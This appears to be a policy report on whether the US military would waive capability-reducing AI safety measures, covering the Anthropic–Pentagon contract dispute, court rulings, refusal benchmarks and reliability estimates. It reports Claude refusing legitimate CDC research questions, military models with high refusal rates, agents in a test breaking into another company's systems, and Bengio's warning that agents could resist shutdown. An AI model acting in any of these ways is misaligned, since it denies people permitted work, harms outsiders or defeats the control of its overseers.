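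The Pentagon could exempt a whole class of weapons from the senior review, without signing a waiver, by moving the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than starting again, and warned that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapon" meant.

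The Pentagon has a practical reason to want a lighter approval process. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Having three of the Pentagon's most senior officials approve each design twice is manageable for a few expensive weapons, but would be much harder for a stream of cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks. Vincent's list of milestones for the command does not include a revised directive.

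Hegseth's memo on weapons for shooting down drones, signed on 28 September, suggests one way to shorten reviews without abolishing them, though it is not an AI rule. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change has created a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

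Some of these changes only remove duplication. But an official who refuses approval must now justify the refusal in writing, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of the weapon. As a result, cautious reviewers will probably refuse less often, whether or not the systems have become safer.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The armed forces' targeting doctrine sets out how they decide what to attack. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition and described it in a June report, which NDTV republished.

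According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates an action and the machine assists. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rival countries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and contains new material on protecting civilians. It acknowledges that AI decisions raise serious moral and legal problems and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

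A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be true alongside the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. The doctrine does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09, but it shows that planners expect to need weapons of the kind covered by the directive's senior review. Their reason is that an opponent may not accept the same loss of capability, which is the reason armed forces have usually given for refusing such a loss.

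### Guidelines that need no waiver

In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with a broader set of six tenets for what it calls "responsible AI", including testing, oversight and continuous monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of the tenets for GAO, pointed out that a memo does not have the status of a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials therefore do not need a waiver to depart from the tenets.

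GAO surveyed the officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey cannot establish how common these problems are.

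In February 2026 the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for putting its responsible AI principles into practice.

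Directive 3000.09 also requires senior reviewers to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with that plan. They have therefore been measuring weapons against a standard that the department has only partly completed, without anyone having to decide to relax the review.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software

The Pentagon imposed a safety rule on its own use of AI in a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a human must review and approve any change an AI makes to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, remain fully accountable for it, and record which models they used.

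ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* lists national security systems among the software that the instruction covers, so they are not exempt. Unlike the tenets, this is a formal instruction, and Davies issued it under a president who had just ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI. She presented it as a way to use more AI, arguing that teams will adopt the tools more confidently if they know how to manage the risks.

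Complying with the rule mainly takes money or time. Suppose an AI tool proposes 50 changes a day to a missile's guidance software, and an engineer can properly check ten. The Pentagon can hire four more engineers or accept a slower schedule. Once the engineers have approved a change, the review has not reduced the missile's range, and it has made the missile more likely to hit its target. During a war, however, a slow review could delay an urgent fix, and that delay would start to look like a loss of capability.

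The Pentagon also has unusually strong reasons to enforce this rule on itself. Faulty code in a missile endangers the crew that fires it, and a hidden weakness could let an enemy take control. Secrecy supports more restrictions here, although it has often been used to argue for exempting the military. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers may enter unpublished code or designs only into AI tools that the department has approved and that run on its own systems.

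## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon sets some of its own limits on AI, such as requiring a human to approve AI-written changes to critical code. But in early 2026 it rejected two limits written by Anthropic, one of its suppliers. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic sued, and the government had to file its emails and memos in court, so the public knows far more about this negotiation than about most military contracts.

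### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the dispute's history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025, and in July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

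These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor block a forbidden use. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitoring software could not intervene.

Anthropic's prohibitions did not make Claude slower or less accurate at anything, whereas the safer explosive that the Navy refused for the W88 warhead would have shortened the missile's range. No statute required the prohibitions, so the Pentagon needed either a contract change from Anthropic or another supplier, rather than an exemption from a safety law.

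### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

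Anthropic had different reasons for each prohibition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's best models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

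Amodei's objection to surveillance was mostly about the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He also worried that Claude might be unreliable and collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

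Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. In his view, the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

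Amodei denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said that the limits concerned only broad areas of use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the Pentagon had a valid concern. A company that grants exceptions one at a time during an operation has an operational role, and a commander can't plan an operation that depends on phoning a supplier for permission.

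The Pentagon's argument about democracy is also serious, since voters can replace a president but not the head of Anthropic. But it is weaker as a guarantee of safety, because the executive branch writes many of the rules that determine what is "lawful". These include the directive on autonomous weapons, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews it requires. The principle that the government decides how to use its tools also does not oblige a company to sell them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and repeatedly offered to help it switch.

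### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

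The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. It is not clear that this would have given Hegseth what he wanted, because Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude and he was asking for different terms. Regulations under the Act generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that a ban on certain military uses isn't a regular sales term. Forcing Anthropic to train a new model without safeguards would have gone further, because the company did not already sell such a model.

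Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court has had to decide these questions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Still, an official who really feared sabotage by a company would be unlikely to demand more of its software.

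### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

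Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army, for example, from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose such a ban.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude the day after Trump's post, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models.

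The formal designation was dated 3 March. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post and applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal, two days after writing a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

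### The phase-out memo

In a memo on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Press reports, which dated the memo to 6 March, said it also allowed exemptions. An office could ask to keep Claude for mission-critical work if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan to reduce the risk. Lin did not mention the exemptions in her account.

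This waiver protected a capability. Most waivers in defence law excuse the military from rules that others made, but the Pentagon had made this rule itself, on security grounds, and allowed exceptions where losing the software would do the most harm.

There was a good reason for the exemptions, since American forces were in combat and suddenly removing a tool could have endangered them. Amodei made the same argument when he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. But the exemptions are hard to reconcile with Michael's warning, in a memo three days earlier, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. If that danger was real, it was greatest in the mission-critical work for which the exemptions allowed Claude to stay in use.

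The government remained interested in Anthropic's models. In April the company announced it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. In June Trump gave agencies a more formal way to keep an uncooperative supplier: the one-year waiver in NSPM-11.

### What the other laboratories accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms sound like Anthropic's two limits, but Altman also said that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in its law and policy. If a contract only repeats current policy, it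 gives little protection when the Pentagon changes that policy.

OpenAI also promised technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked internal post, then apologised for the tone and said the post did not reflect his considered views. An angry message from a competitor is weak evidence about OpenAI's contract. In principle, software that can block forbidden requests is a stronger safeguard than a promise not to make them, and Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Gov could not block any requests.

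Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard too. Under Hegseth's January policy, any company selling AI to the Pentagon was supposed to accept it. Without the full texts of the contracts, it is hard to know what safeguards Google and xAI have, or how firm OpenAI's safeguards are. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

These other suppliers limit what one company's refusal can achieve. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, at least on paper, but it could not stop the Pentagon from building them with another company's model.

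### The ruling in California

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended Trump's order and one of the designations on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

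Lin made the suspension permanent on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. Michael's memo also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.

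The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system or secretly subvert it. Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term was not sabotage. Michael wrote the Pentagon's entire written case, which was four pages long, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research.

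On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. A week later Michael warned only about future updates, which the Pentagon could decline to install.

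Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. It remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard its challenge to the second designation. On 8 April the court refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The judges, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The Supreme Court had deferred to the Navy over sonar in much the same way.

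The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" to include simply arranging or controlling a product. On that reading, Anthropic's motives did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malicious intent.

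The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but thought following them would not have changed the outcome.

According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two incidents to show that the Pentagon's fear of an uncooperative model was reasonable. In one, Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. In the other, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin had given both incidents much less weight. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

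The refusals at the disease agency come closest in this dispute to a capability penalty, because the model itself produced them and they interfered with legitimate work. Nobody needed a waiver to remove them, since no law required the safeguards and Anthropic was willing to adjust them. One episode at a civilian agency is weak evidence of what the armed forces would do if a law required such safeguards.

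Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests might count as a supply-chain risk, however good its intentions. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Pentagon could use the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

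On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover almost every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a forecast on.

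The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Lin's order still blocked the first designation, but the second was in force, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

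## Whether a capability penalty on AI would be waived for defence

Unlike Anthropic's two contract limits, many proposed AI safety measures would reduce performance, because they restrict what a system may do or delay its release. Few laws require such measures yet, so nobody can observe whether governments would waive them for their armed forces. Any answer is a forecast based on how earlier exemptions worked and what defence officials say they want.

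### Four kinds of penalty

The most drastic proposal is to build AI that advises but does not act. Most leading developers are working on agents, which plan and take actions towards a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a very capable agent might pursue goals nobody intended and resist being switched off. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" instead. One part would generate theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no goals of its own and no memory between questions.

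Suppose a navy is hunting a submarine. An agent could send out drones, read their signals and redirect them within seconds. A Scientist AI could only estimate the chance that the submarine was in each area, and officers would have to decide where to send the drones. Waiting for their decisions might let the submarine escape. The Scientist AI is still a research plan, so it is hard to say how much performance a military would lose by using it.

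Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to check an agent's proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm. The agent then loses only the blocked actions and the time the checks take.

The second penalty is human approval. If an officer needs 30 seconds to approve each action, a plan with 50 actions takes 25 minutes longer. The delay hardly matters when planning next month's fuel deliveries, but it makes shooting down an incoming missile impossible.

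The third is refusal, where developers train a model to decline some requests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. The models rarely refused, but the questions they refused tended to be about important subjects, such as when troops may attack or how they should treat detainees. Two small models refused questions about weapons control, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their filters. The researchers had removed violent wording from the questions, so the test may understate how often soldiers would meet refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of up to 98.2% on questions developed by US Army and special forces veterans, and argues that closed military models should never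 refuse.

The fourth penalty is slower release. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) notes that the period was cut from 90 days and that the scheme is voluntary.

A rough calculation shows how far such a delay would set back an army that also had to wait. In 2025 the research organisation METR found that the length of task AI agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the longest tasks an army's agents could complete would be about 9% shorter if it were 30 days behind, and about a quarter shorter if it were 90 days behind. If the length doubles every four months, the reductions are 16% and 40%.

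But under this order the government gets the models first, without the delay that applies to others. Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece, suggests that this head start is the scheme's real use, including for offensive hacking. Armed forces would therefore have little reason to seek a waiver.

### How a small penalty compounds

A safeguard that makes an AI agent slightly less reliable at each step can make it much less likely to complete a long task. Suppose an agent arranges a fuel convoy in 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If it completes each step 99% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. If a safeguard lowers its reliability at each step to 98%, that chance falls to about 36%.

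Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results were roughly consistent with this simple model, with agents having a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. In the convoy example, the safeguard cuts the half-life from 69 steps to 34. On Ord's model, an agent that succeeds half the time on 70-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

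Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicted 33%. This may be because an agent that makes one mistake tends to build on it. But the average completion rate for ten models barely changed between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%). The convoy figures therefore illustrate how sensitive long tasks are to small losses, but do not forecast the performance of any particular system.

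They also assume that a stalled step ruins the task. If the agent can ask an officer for help instead, one extra stall per hundred steps means one interruption every two convoys, a minor nuisance. A safeguard can even improve performance. If a reviewer corrects half the mistakes of an agent that is 98% reliable at each step, reliability rises to 99% a step and the chance of completing the convoy rises from 36% to 61%. Armed forces therefore have much more reason to resist safeguards that stop a task than ones that refer a step to a person or correct an error.

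### A rule for predicting what an agency accepts

Under a simple rule devised for this report, a defence agency accepts a safeguard when the performance it loses is worth less than the reduction in expected harm to the agency's own mission. Society should accept the safeguard in more cases, because it also counts the reduced harm to outsiders.

Suppose a safeguard on a military logistics agent costs $10 million a year in lost performance. It prevents accidents that would cost the army $4 million a year and civilians another $20 million. The army would reject the safeguard because it would lose $10 million to save $4 million, even though society as a whole would save $24 million. If the lost performance were worth $30 million, both would reject the safeguard and a waiver would be reasonable. If it were worth $3 million, the army would adopt the safeguard without being told to. An outside rule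 therefore matters most, and a waiver does the most damage, when the lost performance is worth between $4 million and $24 million.

The table compares the rule's predictions with six cases.

| Safeguard | Performance lost | Harm to the service prevented | Prediction | What the service did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer explosive in the W88 | Substantial | Officials thought it tiny | Reject | Rejected it |
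| Extra limits on Navy sonar | Substantial, according to the Navy | Almost none | Reject | Fought them in court |
| Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe | Possible delay | Officers thought it small | Reject | Resisted until Kennedy insisted |
| Strict naval reactor rules | Some speed and space | Large | Accept | Accepted them |
| Less sensitive bombs | Often small | Large | Accept | Weapon offices resisted |
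| Electrical safety devices in warheads | Very small | Probably large | Accept | Installed them slowly |

The rule gets four cases right, but this is a weak test because most of the estimates of lost performance and harm came from the services themselves. An admiral who dislikes a safeguard can overstate how much it reduces performance. The two cases the rule gets wrong are more informative, because in both the armed forces neglected safeguards that would have protected their own people. The office that decides on a weapon often has a narrower interest than the service as a whole. It may be judged on range or delivery dates, while another office deals with the accidents.

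The rule also helps explain why legal immunity matters. If outsiders could sue, the agency would bear some of the harm they suffer, much as the Navy's reactor programme bore the risk of losing access to foreign ports.

### Why waivers are likely

Rivalry is the main reason to expect waivers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth judged losing capability to be the greater risk before knowing how large either risk would be for any given system.

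He has also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The requirements it targets include testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says such barriers are "now treated as operational risks". The team doing this work belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. It is unclear whether the board could waive that review, because the directive on autonomous weapons leaves such waivers to the deputy secretary.

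Secrecy makes waivers easier to grant and harder to notice. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders who don't know what the tests are can't tell whether a military version of a model went through them.

The law would do little to prevent a waiver either, since legislators who write a new AI safety law can copy the EU's military exclusion or the undefined waiver tests in American environmental law.

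### Why commanders might keep some safeguards

The best argument against this forecast is that commanders need weapons they can control. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz find support for this argument in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. In his reading, agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum mostly continues Biden's policy, especially in holding commanders responsible for how they use AI.

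Horowitz also doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Nguyen notes that the memorandum moves testing into the national-security agencies, whereas the Biden administration had relied on a civilian standards body. That could make the tests more relevant to combat, but it also gives the agencies that buy the systems more influence over the tests.

History gives some reason to hope that a capability penalty on AI would not be waived for defence. The armed forces accepted strict limits on reactors and warhead design, and eventually locks on many nuclear weapons, even though each could reduce performance. In 2026 the Pentagon made it a rule that a human must approve AI-written changes to critical code, which shows that officials can impose safeguards on themselves even when they are in a hurry.

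The two arguments mostly apply to different safeguards. A commander wants an AI system that obeys orders, so defence agencies will probably keep off switches and tests for erratic behaviour. They have much less reason to keep refusals that block something they have decided to do, even if those refusals would make outsiders safer. Whether they keep human approval will likely depend on the time available. An unsigned forecast in Small Wars Journal predicted that the revised directive on autonomous weapons would relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping humans involved in lethal ones.

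Whether defence would get a waiver is hardest to predict for advice-only AI. An intelligence analyst might lose little by using it, but a drone squadron could lose most of the benefit of AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent "for military or economic purposes" by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. So a government that built a Scientist AI for safety would still have to stop its own armed forces from turning it into an agent.

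### The argument over military safety standards

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the arms-race argument itself endangers the military. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) point out that American engineers developed formal risk analysis during the Cold War race with the Soviet Union. They argue that AI companies are now using a supposed race with China to justify much lower standards.

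Khlaaf and West complain mainly that nobody has settled how safe military AI must be. In traditional engineering, a society first decides what risk it will tolerate. Engineers then make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that a system meets that standard for a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have borrowed the term but rely on general tests of a model's abilities and attempts to provoke harmful answers. A model that solves puzzles well may still be poor at identifying targets in a war zone.

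A common scale for safety equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system, has four levels. At the lowest, the equipment may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. An AI system doing such a job in 50 steps would have to be about 99.8% reliable at each step to reach the lowest level. To reach the highest, it could fail at only about two steps in a million. The convoy agent, which is 99% reliable at each step, would fall far short of even the lowest level.

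Khlaaf and West want elected bodies and the public to help decide how much risk to tolerate, and want the military to keep its existing standards in the meantime. In a comment republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called the existing guardrails on generative AI "deeply lacking" for high-stakes decisions and surveillance. This is a reason to test guardrails more carefully, but an official who wants to waive them could also use it as an excuse, arguing that they don't work anyway.

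Few people seem to have answered Khlaaf and West directly, but others have made relevant counterarguments. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, disputes that military AI is ungoverned. He told Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. This is a fair reply to the claim that an exclusion from civilian law means no rules at all, but it is less reassuring in the United States, where a board now exists to waive such standards. Nguyen's reading of NSPM-11 may also answer Khlaaf and West, though it depends on agencies doing the testing well.

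The Cold War record is also worse than Khlaaf and West suggest. The Pentagon took decades to bring its warheads up to the safety standards it set in 1968, and those standards came from defence officials, with little of the democratic debate that Khlaaf and West recommend. Their evidence that AI is too inaccurate for military use is from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. None of this undermines their main point, that somebody should set an acceptable failure rate before deployment.

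### How AI differs from earlier military technology

A safety exemption for tanks mostly affects tanks, but one for military AI can also affect civilian uses, because the same model can plan air strikes for one customer and answer insurance queries for another. The Spanish company Indra, for example, leads a European military project on automated responses to cyber incidents and sells an AI product aimed at both defence and civilian infrastructure.

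The EU's AI Act covers a military system only once someone puts it to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the campaign group EDRi told Besliu that this is too late, because regulators cannot then fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. The EU also has no single body that tracks AI systems from its defence research fund after a project ends.

The civilian market can influence the military one when a supplier sells the same product to both, but Anthropic's separate Claude Gov shows that an important military customer can get its own version.

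Exemptions are harder to contain for AI models than for vehicles. An army can keep an unsafe truck on its base, but a model is a file that a thief or careless contractor can copy perfectly. If a developer removes a model's refusals for an army, a criminal who steals the file gets a model without those refusals, and the army cannot recall it.

Exempting a defence programme could also put competitive pressure on civilian companies. Suppose two developers each need six months of safety tests before releasing a new model, and one gets an exemption for a defence contract. It can use those six months to learn from real users and improve the civilian version it plans to sell later. Its rival would then have a good reason to ask for the same exemption. Something similar happened when the Energy Department, which had the power to approve its own reactors, extended that power to cover the reactors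 of private companies hoping to sell electricity. Bengio and colleagues think commercial and military competition already favours more autonomous systems, partly because companies and governments fear falling behind.

Khlaaf and West worry that weak military standards could gradually become the model for civilian ones. This is plausible because engineers often share methods between military and civilian work, but nobody has measured how much it happens with AI.

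The last difference is that an AI agent with internet access can affect strangers almost immediately, whereas Hanford's waste took years to reach its neighbours' groundwater. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Failures like this increase the harm to outsiders, which a defence agency has less reason to count, but they may also increase the harm to the agency, because the armed forces depend on many of the same networks and suppliers.

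### What each remedy would need

One remedy is a narrower exclusion that exempts the use of AI in combat but not the training of the model or its use for office work. The military would not have to reveal any secrets, and most administrative software would remain under civilian law. But developers train a general model before anyone knows all its uses, so legislators would have to decide which duties belong to the developer and which to the user. They would also need to base the exclusion on the task, because an exclusion for anything an army owns would cover its payroll software.

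Waivers that expire would suit cases where the need is real but may not last. Congress would have to put the underlying safeguard in a statute, since the Pentagon's board can waive anything else. Congress has begun to legislate in this area. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 contains binding requirements on AI cybersecurity and on teams to assess AI systems (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Nguyen wants Congress to go further by writing the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law and paying for independent evaluation.

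A good waiver law would make the agency measure the penalty before asking for relief, for example by running the same tasks with and without the safeguard and reporting both success rates. This would show whether a safeguard cuts success from 61% to 36% or merely adds a minute. The reports could be classified and the number of waivers made public. But the yearly exemptions for Groom Lake show that renewal can become routine, and Congress ended several reporting requirements in 2000. The law should therefore require a new measurement for each renewal, which would also show when a better model had made the waiver unnecessary.

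Outside inspectors would need security clearances, technical skill, enough computing power to run their own tests, and a legal right to see the model. The EPA's visit to Groom Lake and Britain's licensing of its warhead factories show that secrecy need not prevent inspection. But an agency can easily weaken inspectors by withholding documents or leaving seats empty, as the American Safety Board shows. Inspectors would also need the power to stop a deployment, or at least to take a dispute to Congress quickly.

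They would also need independence from the people who want the system deployed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety now answer informally to a White House office. This would make the centre a less convincing check on a military programme that the White House wanted to speed up, though it does not prove that anyone has changed a test result.

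Reciprocal limits between states would deal with rivalry most directly. Much of the disadvantage of a safeguard depends on what rivals do, because an army that waits for human approval loses less if its opponent waits too. Bengio and colleagues argue that global coordination is the only way out of such a race, and hope that safer AI with most of the same benefits would make agreement easier.

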